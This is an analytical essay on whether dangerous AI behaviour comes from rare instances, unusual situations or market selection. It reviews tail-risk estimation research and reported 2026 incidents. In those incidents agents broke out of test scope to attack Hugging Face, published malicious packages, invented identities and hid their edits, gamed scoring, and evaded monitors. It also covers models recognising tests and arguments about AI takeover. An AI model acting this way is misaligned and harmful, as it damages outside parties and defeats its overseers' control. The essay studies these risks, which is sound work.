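Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does with an open-ended task. They made these forecasts for only one model and assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In all their experiments, deployments were at most a thousand times larger than tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

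That expectation is optimistic. All the system prompts came from one template that combined a domain, a tone and a few other settings, so they varied much less than the configurations customers invent. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 will usually not reflect a rare combination that makes an agent dangerous, so the line will miss that combination even if it fits the scores well.

### Rare outputs from the same prompt

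An instance can also misbehave by chance, when the model chooses unusual words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by putting 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74 per cent of the requests at least once over 10,000 random runs.

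Ten thousand runs per request is too many for routine testing, so the team used importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for having done so. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering the internal activity associated with refusing. They then drew answers from a mixture of the two versions and gave each harmful answer this weight:

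weight = probability under the original model / probability under the sampling model

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 runs and the sampling model once in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the sampling model will be harmful. If each harmful answer has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred runs of the original model would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing even one harmful answer. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

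For the chance version, the more important finding is that small changes in wording can greatly raise the estimated probability of a harmful answer. The team had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the most effective rewording. Ten thousand ordinary runs could not confirm the first figure, but ordinary sampling did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. If both figures are right, running that rewording once is about as likely to produce a harmful answer as running the original request 200,000 times.

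These results are about models obeying harmful requests, though, and a model that obeys a user is not pursuing an aim of its own. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often models flatter users or make things up in response to innocent questions, but they did not estimate how often models seek power.

They then used a test set of about 2,300 rewordings to forecast the worst of about 5,400 others, and the forecasts were accurate. This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The split was also random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups.

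Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, reduced the number of runs further. They blended the next-word scores of the small model Qwen 3 4B with those of a version with its refusals largely disabled, and measured how often various blends complied with harmful requests. As the blend approached the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line, which they extended to estimate rates too low to observe. They needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to distinguish prompts that occasionally succeeded in 100,000 runs from those that never did. This tests how well the method ranks prompts, not whether its estimated rates are accurate. They also caution that the straight line is an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

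Both methods depend on a second model that readily does what the original rarely does. For harmful requests, such a model is easy to make by removing refusals. For power-seeking over a long task, developers would need a model that seeks power in the ways the original occasionally would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the second model rarely follows the paths by which the original fails, a few samples with enormous weights can dominate the estimate, or the estimate can collapse.

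### Forecasts compared with real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next answer. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these answers, and then how often they appeared in real conversations once the newer model was in use.

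Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

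This method counts failures and does not extrapolate, so it cannot reliably detect very rare ones. Williams and colleagues note that a failure happening once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10 per cent.

Their work also casts doubt on the assumption that models behave alike in tests and in real use. When they asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of the real conversations. A two-option question about resisting shutdown is presumably just as easy to recognise. If a model answers such questions more cautiously because it recognises a test, a line fitted to its answers will underestimate how likely it is to resist shutdown in real use, however many questions the testers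 ask.

### From one answer to a long task

Forecasting how often a behaviour will appear in a single answer seems realistic to within roughly a factor of ten, if the test resembles real use and the behaviour already has a measurable probability. This does not extend to a campaign for power. In the worked example, the top configuration in 100,000 makes the misaligned choice with a probability of 0.94. If a campaign required 200 such choices, all independent, this configuration would complete it only about three times in a million.

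An even chance of completing the campaign would require a probability of 0.9965 per choice. On the same line, about one configuration in 34 million reaches that level, but this figure depends heavily on the slope, a. If the line still passed through the same point at one in 1,000, the figure would be one in 2.5 million with a = −1.5 and about one in 450 million with a = −2.5. Errors of that size in the slope are normal when it is estimated from only ten points, so the forecast is almost useless for 200 answers, although it is useful for one.

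The choices in a real campaign would not be independent either. An instance that had taken one forbidden step might be more likely to take the next, or it might reconsider. Jones and colleagues posed each question separately, so their data don't cover this. Testers also can't read off the probability of a whole campaign as they can the probability of a letter. They would have to run the entire task many times under each system prompt, and if the model abandoned the plan in every run, there would be no scores to fit.

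Researchers who study rare outputs recognise this gap. The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, tested early methods on single next words from tiny models, but its paper *Low probability estimation in language models* says the real worry is long chains of text and the execution of plans. Angell and colleagues limited their experiments to single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They propose extending importance sampling to conversations with a simulated user, but the weights would then multiply across turns, compounding any mismatch between the two models.

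A method that works in stages may suit long tasks better. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat the process at a higher level of severity. They calculate the probability of the most severe behaviour by multiplying together the share of prompts that pass each stage, so three stages that each keep one prompt in ten reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They have used the method only to study overlong and repetitive answers, with artificial prompts, and they warn that their figures are not estimates of rates in real use.

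Testers could measure persistence in a similar way. They could save every run in which an agent is still pursuing a forbidden outcome after 50 steps, restart many copies from that point, and count how many are still pursuing it after 100. Repeating this would let them reach 200 steps without millions of complete runs. They would also learn whether agents that have persisted for a long time are less likely to give up. Neither METR's task results nor any forecast of single answers can establish that.

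## Were the incidents of 2026 the work of a few unusual instances?

In several tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations, sometimes after many hours of work. If the chance version explains these incidents, a few unusual instances should have caused them, and most instances in the same situation should have behaved acceptably.

The overall rate of misbehaviour can't settle this, because it combines two quantities:

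rate of misbehaviour = share of runs in a risky situation × share that misbehave in that situation

Suppose one run in 100,000 misbehaves. This could be because one instance in 100,000 has a strange disposition and would misbehave almost anywhere, or because one run in 80,000 reaches a risky situation in which 80 per cent of instances would misbehave. If the situation is to blame, a tester who recreates it will probably see the misbehaviour on the first attempt, whereas a tester looking for a strange instance could do thousands of runs without finding one.

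It therefore matters what share of the instances in each setting took part, whether a few started and others followed, and whether a different situation or model would have changed the outcome.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks the agent to use it to retrieve secret text. Over several days, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the records at its offices for six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

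OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Those 700 were more than half of the agents that exchanged messages, but at most a few percent of all the agents launched.

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
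| All agents launched | tens of thousands | 3.5 per cent, if there were 20,000 |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58 per cent |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90 per cent |

The 1,200 include agents whose runs ended before there was an attack to join, so the last row best shows how instances behaved when they could join. METR cautions that some of them may have taken part only briefly, but joining was still normal in that setting. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators describe only one that stayed out entirely because it judged the activity malicious. An automated search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

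Another possible explanation for the first row is that the agents that reached the board were a minority already more willing than the rest to break rules. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they can't show how the others differed. But circumstances explain at least part of the difference. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these targets. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and assigned the tasks evenly, 6,000 to 8,000 of them had impossible tasks, and most of those never reached the board. Luck, skill, running time or disposition could have determined which ones did.

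A few agents started the July incident. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a board by posting a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents were posting. About ten hours after the board began, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the founder's notes and started organising the others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this organiser. The founder had also suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. A different agent found some on 10 July, and early the next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

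The founder seems to have been replaceable. Other agents had set up a separate message board about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge. OpenAI dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, and says agents compromised the shared service and caused an outage in early July. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased the old messages. Agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first new runs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs of this kind. The behaviour returned so quickly after the reset that it is unlikely to have depended on one exceptional instance.

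Having many agents helped mainly by giving them more chances to find an opening. If each of 700 agents has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a particular way in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent, and because the agents share a board, one success is enough for all of them. The agent that finds the opening may be exceptionally lucky or skilled without being more goal-directed than the others.

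The agents also had a common reason to attack. They could already work out the secret text, but they expected the scoring system to disqualify them for obtaining it improperly, and hoped that Hugging Face's data would help them fool it. In fact, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It found an interest in the scoring system in 97, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The investigators did not check these labels closely. Their analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

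About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as "highly persistent" and as the main driver of the incident. About 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the internal model also had more instances on the board. A search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If Sol supplied 5 per cent of 700 attackers, about 29 per cent of its agents on the board joined, compared with about 62 per cent of the internal model's. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the internal model's agents were more likely to join, and that joining was far from rare even among Sol's.

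### AISI's 122 runs

A smaller incident later in July allows a cleaner comparison of models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, was asking agents to break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

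| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 44% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | – |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 82% |

At the overall rate, 20 runs have an 82 per cent chance of producing at least one case. Anybody who ran the same test a few dozen times should have expected to see this behaviour, so we can explain why AISI saw it without assuming there were millions of instances.

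The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is probably not due to chance. If both had the same underlying rate, Mythos 5 would account for nine or more of the ten affected runs only about 2 per cent of the time. The absence of cases in the other five models is weaker evidence. They had 44 runs in total, or about nine each on average. Even if all five had the same true rate, finding no cases in 44 runs would be compatible with a rate as high as 6.6 per cent.

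These calculations assume the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. If only three of the ten affected runs (three is an invented figure) had started without such help, the chance of at least one independent case in 20 runs would be 39 per cent.

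The best evidence for the chance version is how unevenly the actions were spread. AISI traces most of them to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nine Mythos 5 runs contained at least one action each, so a single run can account for at most nine of the 17 actions. The effort probably continued through later runs that picked up what the agent had left, but one instance still seems to have gone much further than the rest.

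It is unclear whether that instance had an unusual disposition or had just ended up in an unusual situation. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Faulty instructions can't be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Ordinary instances also break rules in milder ways. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in a set of AISI cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in 7.8 per cent. At Sol's rate, there is an almost even chance of at least one attempt in five runs.

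### Anthropic's seven runs

Anthropic tested more directly whether its own incidents were flukes. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a secret. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Altogether, four models gained access to real systems in seven runs. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

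Such runs were extremely rare among the transcripts Anthropic searched. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found six, or one in 23,500, but missed the January incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many other evaluations, found no further cases as severe, so the overall rate was seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. However, only 9.2 million of these transcripts passed a first scan for signs of internet access, and presumably few of those also involved a hacking task that the agent could not finish as intended. The wider search may also have missed cases, as the first one did. The figure of one in 69 million therefore mostly reflects how rare the situation was.

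To find out what Claude would usually do, Anthropic returned the models to moments just before they took harmful steps and sampled the next turn many times. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of samples taken after it had committed itself to publishing the package. Opus 4.7 held back in about 17 per cent of samples taken when it had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model almost never held back before attacking its target's neighbours on the network. The harmful steps were therefore normal for these models once they had reached those points.

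These samples start partway through a run, so they don't show how unusual it was to get that far. Anthropic also built simulated exercises that began from scratch and had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

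The unusual event in the internal model's incident was that the model ended its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94 per cent chance within 500. But if its decisions are strongly correlated, an instance that doesn't stop early may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know whether the variation is mostly within runs, as in the first case, or between runs, as in the second.

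The Mythos 5 run is also a counterexample to the claim that current systems cannot pursue one outcome for long. The run lasted 1,881 actions, and Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. If an agent's risk of abandoning its goal were the same at every action, it would need a 99.96 per cent chance of keeping the goal each time to have an even chance of lasting that long. Anthropic picked out this run because it went badly, so the run doesn't show how often Mythos 5 is this persistent.

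The run was not fully coherent either. When Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the results of the run's actions one at a time, the instances judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet in its reasoning. This difference would count as inconsistency in a comparison between instances, but failing to treat the results as real made the run more persistent, because it removed the main reason to stop.

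Small changes to the situation had large effects. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before a harmful step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 went on to access the real company's systems in about 69 per cent of unaltered replays, in 23 per cent when the system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and in none when a message from the operator prohibited it. When the instructions let the internal model abandon its task without penalty, it always did so soon after its target went down. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but a configuration error stopped it from ending the task. It then broke into other people's systems, but its attempts to give up make it hard to describe as an unusually determined instance.

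The choice of model also matters, but a model that looks safe in one incident can be among the worst in another. Opus 5 held back in every sample from the Mythos 5 run, but almost never in samples from the internal model's run. Mythos 5, which did worst in its own run, held back in about 38 per cent of samples from the internal model's run.

### Rates in tests and in ordinary use

All these incidents took place in tests without the usual protections. OpenAI's models ran with reduced safeguards, and neither AISI's nor Anthropic's tests used the cyber filters that accompany released models. Anthropic found that the filters for one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A newer monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the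 Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Filters like these reduce the harm agents do, but they may not make agents any less disposed to attempt it.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Both are judgements, not measured rates. Anthropic's count of blocked decisions on its internal platform is closer to a rate, but it doesn't show how many were part of a long unsanctioned effort. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with real ChatGPT conversations measured misbehaviour in single answers.

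How often agents attempt harm depends partly on how often they face situations that could lead to it. Suppose that one ordinary task in a million gives an agent a goal it can't reach by permitted means, a route to outside systems and hours to work. Suppose also that 30 per cent of instances would then act harmfully, as in Anthropic's simulations of its newer models. A company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day would see about three attempts a day before any filter acted. If such situations were a hundred times rarer, it would see about one a month. Laboratory tests can estimate the share of instances that would act harmfully, at least for situations that testers have thought of, but estimating how often those situations arise requires records of real use.

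### Unusual situations

Nearly every agent in a position to join the attack on Hugging Face did so, which does not fit the idea that a few instances with rare dispositions were responsible. Anthropic's incidents don't fit it well either, since the same models usually made the same choices when Anthropic replayed the incidents. AISI's most elaborate case might fit, but nobody has published replays that would show whether other Mythos 5 instances would have done the same. Differences between models explain part of AISI's results and part of the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors, but not why one model behaves so differently from one situation to the next.

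The agents sought power in a limited sense, as a means to a result in a test. They collected credentials and took control of servers, and Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incidents are therefore much better evidence that the agents were persistent than that they wanted lasting control.

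The chance version survives in a broader form, in which chance can produce a dangerous instance by putting an ordinary one in an unusual situation. Each instance has its own task and context, and nobody planned the impossible tasks, the open internet connection or the broken command for giving up. These differences lasted for much or all of a run, as the chance version requires. The chance of getting a dangerous instance then depends on the number of different situations, not the number of copies. Extra copies in the same situation still increase the scale of the misbehavior, because copies that respond alike will mostly misbehave together, as the agents on the message board did.

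This makes the danger easier to test for than a rare disposition, but only once someone has thought of the situation. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

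## Do developers and buyers select for goal-directed systems?

The agents behind the incidents of 2026 got into unusual situations by accident, but their persistence probably came from training and selection. Companies train models to finish difficult work and choose which versions to release, and customers prefer some versions to others. If these choices keep favouring more goal-directed systems, a dangerous degree of goal-directedness could become typical.

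Whether developers and buyers select for goal-directed systems depends on which traits they reward. Customers might pay for an agent's ability to finish long tasks, its persistence when something blocks it, or its success at gaining power. These traits can appear together, but they are different. An agent that reconciles a year of invoices overnight has finished a long task. If it finds a file locked and looks for the figures elsewhere, it has persisted past an obstacle. If it also gives itself access to the payroll system in case that proves useful next year, it has sought power. Customers clearly want finished work, but the selection version of the argument holds only if this demand also favors persistence and power-seeking.

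### Arguments from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019) that developers could select for goal-directed systems even if nobody wanted them. Developers search through a huge number of possible systems and keep those that perform well. A system that seeks influence and understands that people are judging it has a reason to perform well, because good performance gets it more influence. Developers who look only at performance would keep it. Part of this selection happens during training, but the same reasoning applies to a company choosing between finished models.

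This argument shows how influence-seeking systems could survive selection, but not that selection favours them. If influence-seeking and honest systems both get full marks, choosing by marks leaves their proportions unchanged, so influence-seeking systems will be common only if training often produces them. Selection makes them more common only if seeking influence earns better marks, for instance because an agent with more access finishes more tasks.

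Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claimed in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Natural selection needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in success that depend on those traits. Hendrycks thinks AI development already meets these conditions because companies' models differ, each generation builds on the last, and the market rewards the best. He expects competition to make companies and governments hand more decisions to AI systems and adopt the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

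The three conditions establish that selection occurs, but not which traits it favors; seedless grapes, for example, also meet them. The argument that selection favors power-seeking depends on a further claim, which Hendrycks's critics dispute, that the most effective agents tend to seek power.

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a reply by the economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution, argues that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen does not look for ruthlessness in a research assistant and doubts that everybody else does, though some buyers may want ruthless agents.

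Cowen also suggests that people could control AIs with contracts that tie their rewards to their results. In standard economic theory, an agent that cares only about its average reward can take on all the risk of a project, which gives it a full incentive to do the work well. An agent that dislikes risk needs some protection from bad luck, so it will make less effort than is ideal. If AIs stopped making any effort, people would stop investing in them. Cowen asks Hendrycks to build both points into a formal model of the kind that evolutionary biologists and economists routinely use.

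The point about contracts is weaker than the point about pleasing people, because it assumes that an AI wants something people can give or withhold and cannot get it by other means. An AI that worked well in order to stay in use would already care about its own survival, which safety researchers would rather avoid. The point about pleasing people also has a limit, since buyers can end up with a ruthless system without wanting one. A company that hires whichever sales agent brings in the most revenue may find out only later how the agent did it.

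Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, compares AI systems to domestic animals, summarising a paper written with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but they distinguish blind selection from selection by a breeder. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most breeds are friendly because people put down dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding. Boudry's criterion for domestication is human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion because most choose their own mates. By the same criterion, AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which to develop and release.

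People still make the final decision, but they do less of the work leading up to it than when Boudry wrote. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading about a quarter of the work on Anthropic's next models.

The more serious problem with the comparison appears in a passage from Darwin that Boudry quotes to support it: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can see a dog bite, but a developer sees test results and user complaints, and cannot select against a disposition that appears only in situations nobody has tested. Mythos 5 passed Anthropic's selection before the company had tested for the kind of situation in which it later misbehaved. Boudry also concedes that people bred some dogs to be aggressive toward other animals, which shows that domestication produces whatever the breeder wants. Developers who want persistence will get it, along with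 any traits that reliably accompany it.

Boudry's examples from industry have a similar problem. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and a careless airline loses them. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe, which Boudry attributes mainly to public fear of radiation, though he considers the resulting regulation draconian. That example is better evidence that regulation improves safety than that customers do. In both industries, accidents are conspicuous and investigators can usually trace them to a company. But when an AI agent keeps a password it no longer needs, there is no accident to investigate, and its user may never find out.

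Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if people let superintelligent AIs compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive and reproduce, the AIs might well evolve a drive to dominate. But Boudry sees no sign that this is about to happen. Friederich worries less than he used to that evolution will produce selfish AIs, though he still worries about other routes to disaster.

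The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne make a different argument about selection. They say there would be strong selection pressure to design AI systems that are not indifferent to humanity, because a company has no use for an AI with no interest in human affairs. This is their reply to the hope that powerful AI systems will leave humanity alone because destroying it would not serve their goals, though they accept that some systems might turn out to be indifferent.

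Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that a system can care about human affairs without wanting to destroy anybody. If incentives are strong enough to rule out indifferent AIs, the incentives to build AIs with no wish to destroy humanity should be much stronger. Svarc also distinguishes the claim that some power helps with most goals from the claim that, for a wide range of goals, pursuing power is the best strategy even when it destroys humanity. Only the second claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. For example, a parent needs some resources to look after a child but doesn't always benefit from more power.

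The distinction exposes a gap in the selection version, because competition could reward agents for acquiring a little extra access without rewarding them for acquiring as much as possible. The comparison of incentives is less convincing, because incentives affect people's choices only when they can tell the options apart. Nobody would knowingly buy an agent that was planning a takeover, but buyers might still choose one if they couldn't tell it from a safe one.

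### A simple model

Cowen's request for a model is reasonable, and even a crude one shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose customers can choose between a cautious agent that finishes 80 of every 100 tasks and a persistent agent that finishes 90. Each finished task is worth $10. Once in 1,000 tasks, on average, the persistent agent bypasses an obstacle it should have respected and does $5,000 of damage.

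Over 100 tasks, the persistent agent produces $100 more in finished work and $500 more in expected damage. A customer who has to pay for all the damage loses $400 by choosing it. A customer who pays for only a tenth of the damage, because the rest falls on other people, gains $50. In this example, Cowen is right if customers pay for more than a fifth of the damage their agents do, and Hendrycks is right if they pay for less.

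The speed of selection matters as well as its direction. Grace points out that pressure toward goal-directedness has finite strength, so somebody has to show that it is strong enough to make systems dangerously goal-directed within the relevant time. Suppose each agent's sales grow in proportion to its value to the customer. When customers pay for a tenth of the damage, the persistent agent is worth $850 per 100 tasks and the cautious one $800. Starting from 1 per cent of the market, the persistent agent would need 76 rounds of purchasing to reach half. If customers paid for all the damage, the persistent agent would be worth only $400 and would fall from 99 per cent of the market to below half in seven rounds.

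All this assumes that customers know about the damage. A customer who runs 100 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no damage and noticing only that the persistent agent finishes more work. Most small customers would therefore choose that agent even if they were liable for all the damage. A developer that monitored its agents could see the pattern long before any single customer did, because about 1,000 such incidents would occur over a million tasks.

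But even the developer can't learn from an event that hasn't happened yet, and if an agent attempts something catastrophic once in 100 million tasks, a million tasks would probably not include an attempt. After a successful takeover, developers and buyers would also have no chance to choose a different product. Selection can work against such events only indirectly, by eliminating systems that commit milder violations, and this helps only if those systems are also the ones likely to commit severe violations.

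Correlation between traits is just as important in the other direction. When a developer selects for one trait, a second trait changes in proportion to the correlation between them:

expected change in second trait = r × change in selected trait

If two traits have a roughly straight-line relationship, selecting for one changes the other by r times as much, where r is their correlation and both changes are measured in standard deviations. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model and releases the one that finishes the most tasks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this version will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average at finishing tasks. If the correlation between finishing tasks and persistence is 0.5, its persistence will be about 1.25 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between finishing tasks and power-seeking is only 0.1, its power-seeking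 will be about 0.25 standard deviations above average, and if that correlation is negative, its power-seeking will be below average.

These correlations depend on the tasks. An agent gains little by breaking rules when every task has a permitted solution, but when many tasks are impossible by permitted means, as in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, the agents that break rules may be the only ones that finish. A company that ranked its models by their scores on such a test, without checking how the models got those scores, would unintentionally select for rule-breaking.

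### How much agency do buyers want?

Grace expects buyers to choose systems with a moderate degree of agency. They want some goal-directedness because it saves them from planning every step themselves. But if near-perfect maximisers tend to cause disasters because users cannot specify exactly what they want, less extreme systems should cause smaller problems for the same reason. Buyers would then prefer a system that does much of what they ask without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Grace compares this to hiring, where employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw.

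She adds that the level buyers choose will probably be higher than is best for society, because some of the side effects harm other people. A small formula shows how this works. Let g be the degree of agency, b the value of the work that each unit of agency adds, c the size of the side effects, and k the share of the side effects that the buyer pays for:

value to the buyer = b × g − k × c × g²

The squared term makes side effects grow faster than benefits. The buyer does best at g = b / (2kc). This is a middling level in Grace's sense, because either more or less agency would be worth less to the buyer.

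| Situation | Agency the buyer chooses | Total side effects |
|---|---|---|
| b = 10, c = 1, k = 1 | 5 | 25 |
| The work is worth twice as much (b = 20) | 10 | 100 |
| The buyer pays for half the side effects (k = 0.5) | 10 | 100 |
| Side effects are half as large at every level (c = 0.5) | 10 | 50 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where making agents safer at every level of agency leads buyers to choose so much more agency that total harm doubles. This result assumes that benefits keep rising at the same rate. If buyers soon have all the agency they can use, safer agents do less harm. Still, the table shows that the "middling" level rises whenever the work becomes more valuable or the side effects cost the buyer less.

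The main objection to Grace is that competition keeps making the work harder. Systems that do what nobody has done before need new methods, and many effective new methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Rivalry can make even an ordinary objective harder. If one party in an election uses AI to place its advertisements, the other party has to win against an opponent with a powerful AI system. Each side then has a reason to want a more capable agent than it wanted the year before, even though neither has become more tolerant of side effects.

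Demand for agency will not stay where it is today, as this objection says, but a need for new methods doesn't imply a need for dangerous ones. A system that searches for a drug has to be inventive about chemistry, not about how to get into the laboratory. Pharmaceutical companies already discover new treatments with staff who mostly follow rules, and a company could combine many narrow AI systems in the same way. The combination would be goal-directed, but its pursuit of the goal would depend partly on the people coordinating it, who could stop.

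The objection is stronger for elections, trading and war, where the obstacle is an opponent who adapts. In these fields, an unexpected move is valuable because the other side did not prepare for it, and much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. In the formula, b is rising while k is low. Cowen touches on this when asking whether it will be "the finance bots who will end the world". Even in these fields, governments and companies want agents that obey them while being ruthless toward their rivals. Boudry makes this point about killer robots, which no army wants if they also kill their makers. But the persistence an agent learns in getting past an enemy's defences may also help it get past its operator's.

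### What customers pay for

The way companies advertise their models is indirect evidence of what customers want. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model for complex professional work, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the units of text developers pay for. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task, and 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost.

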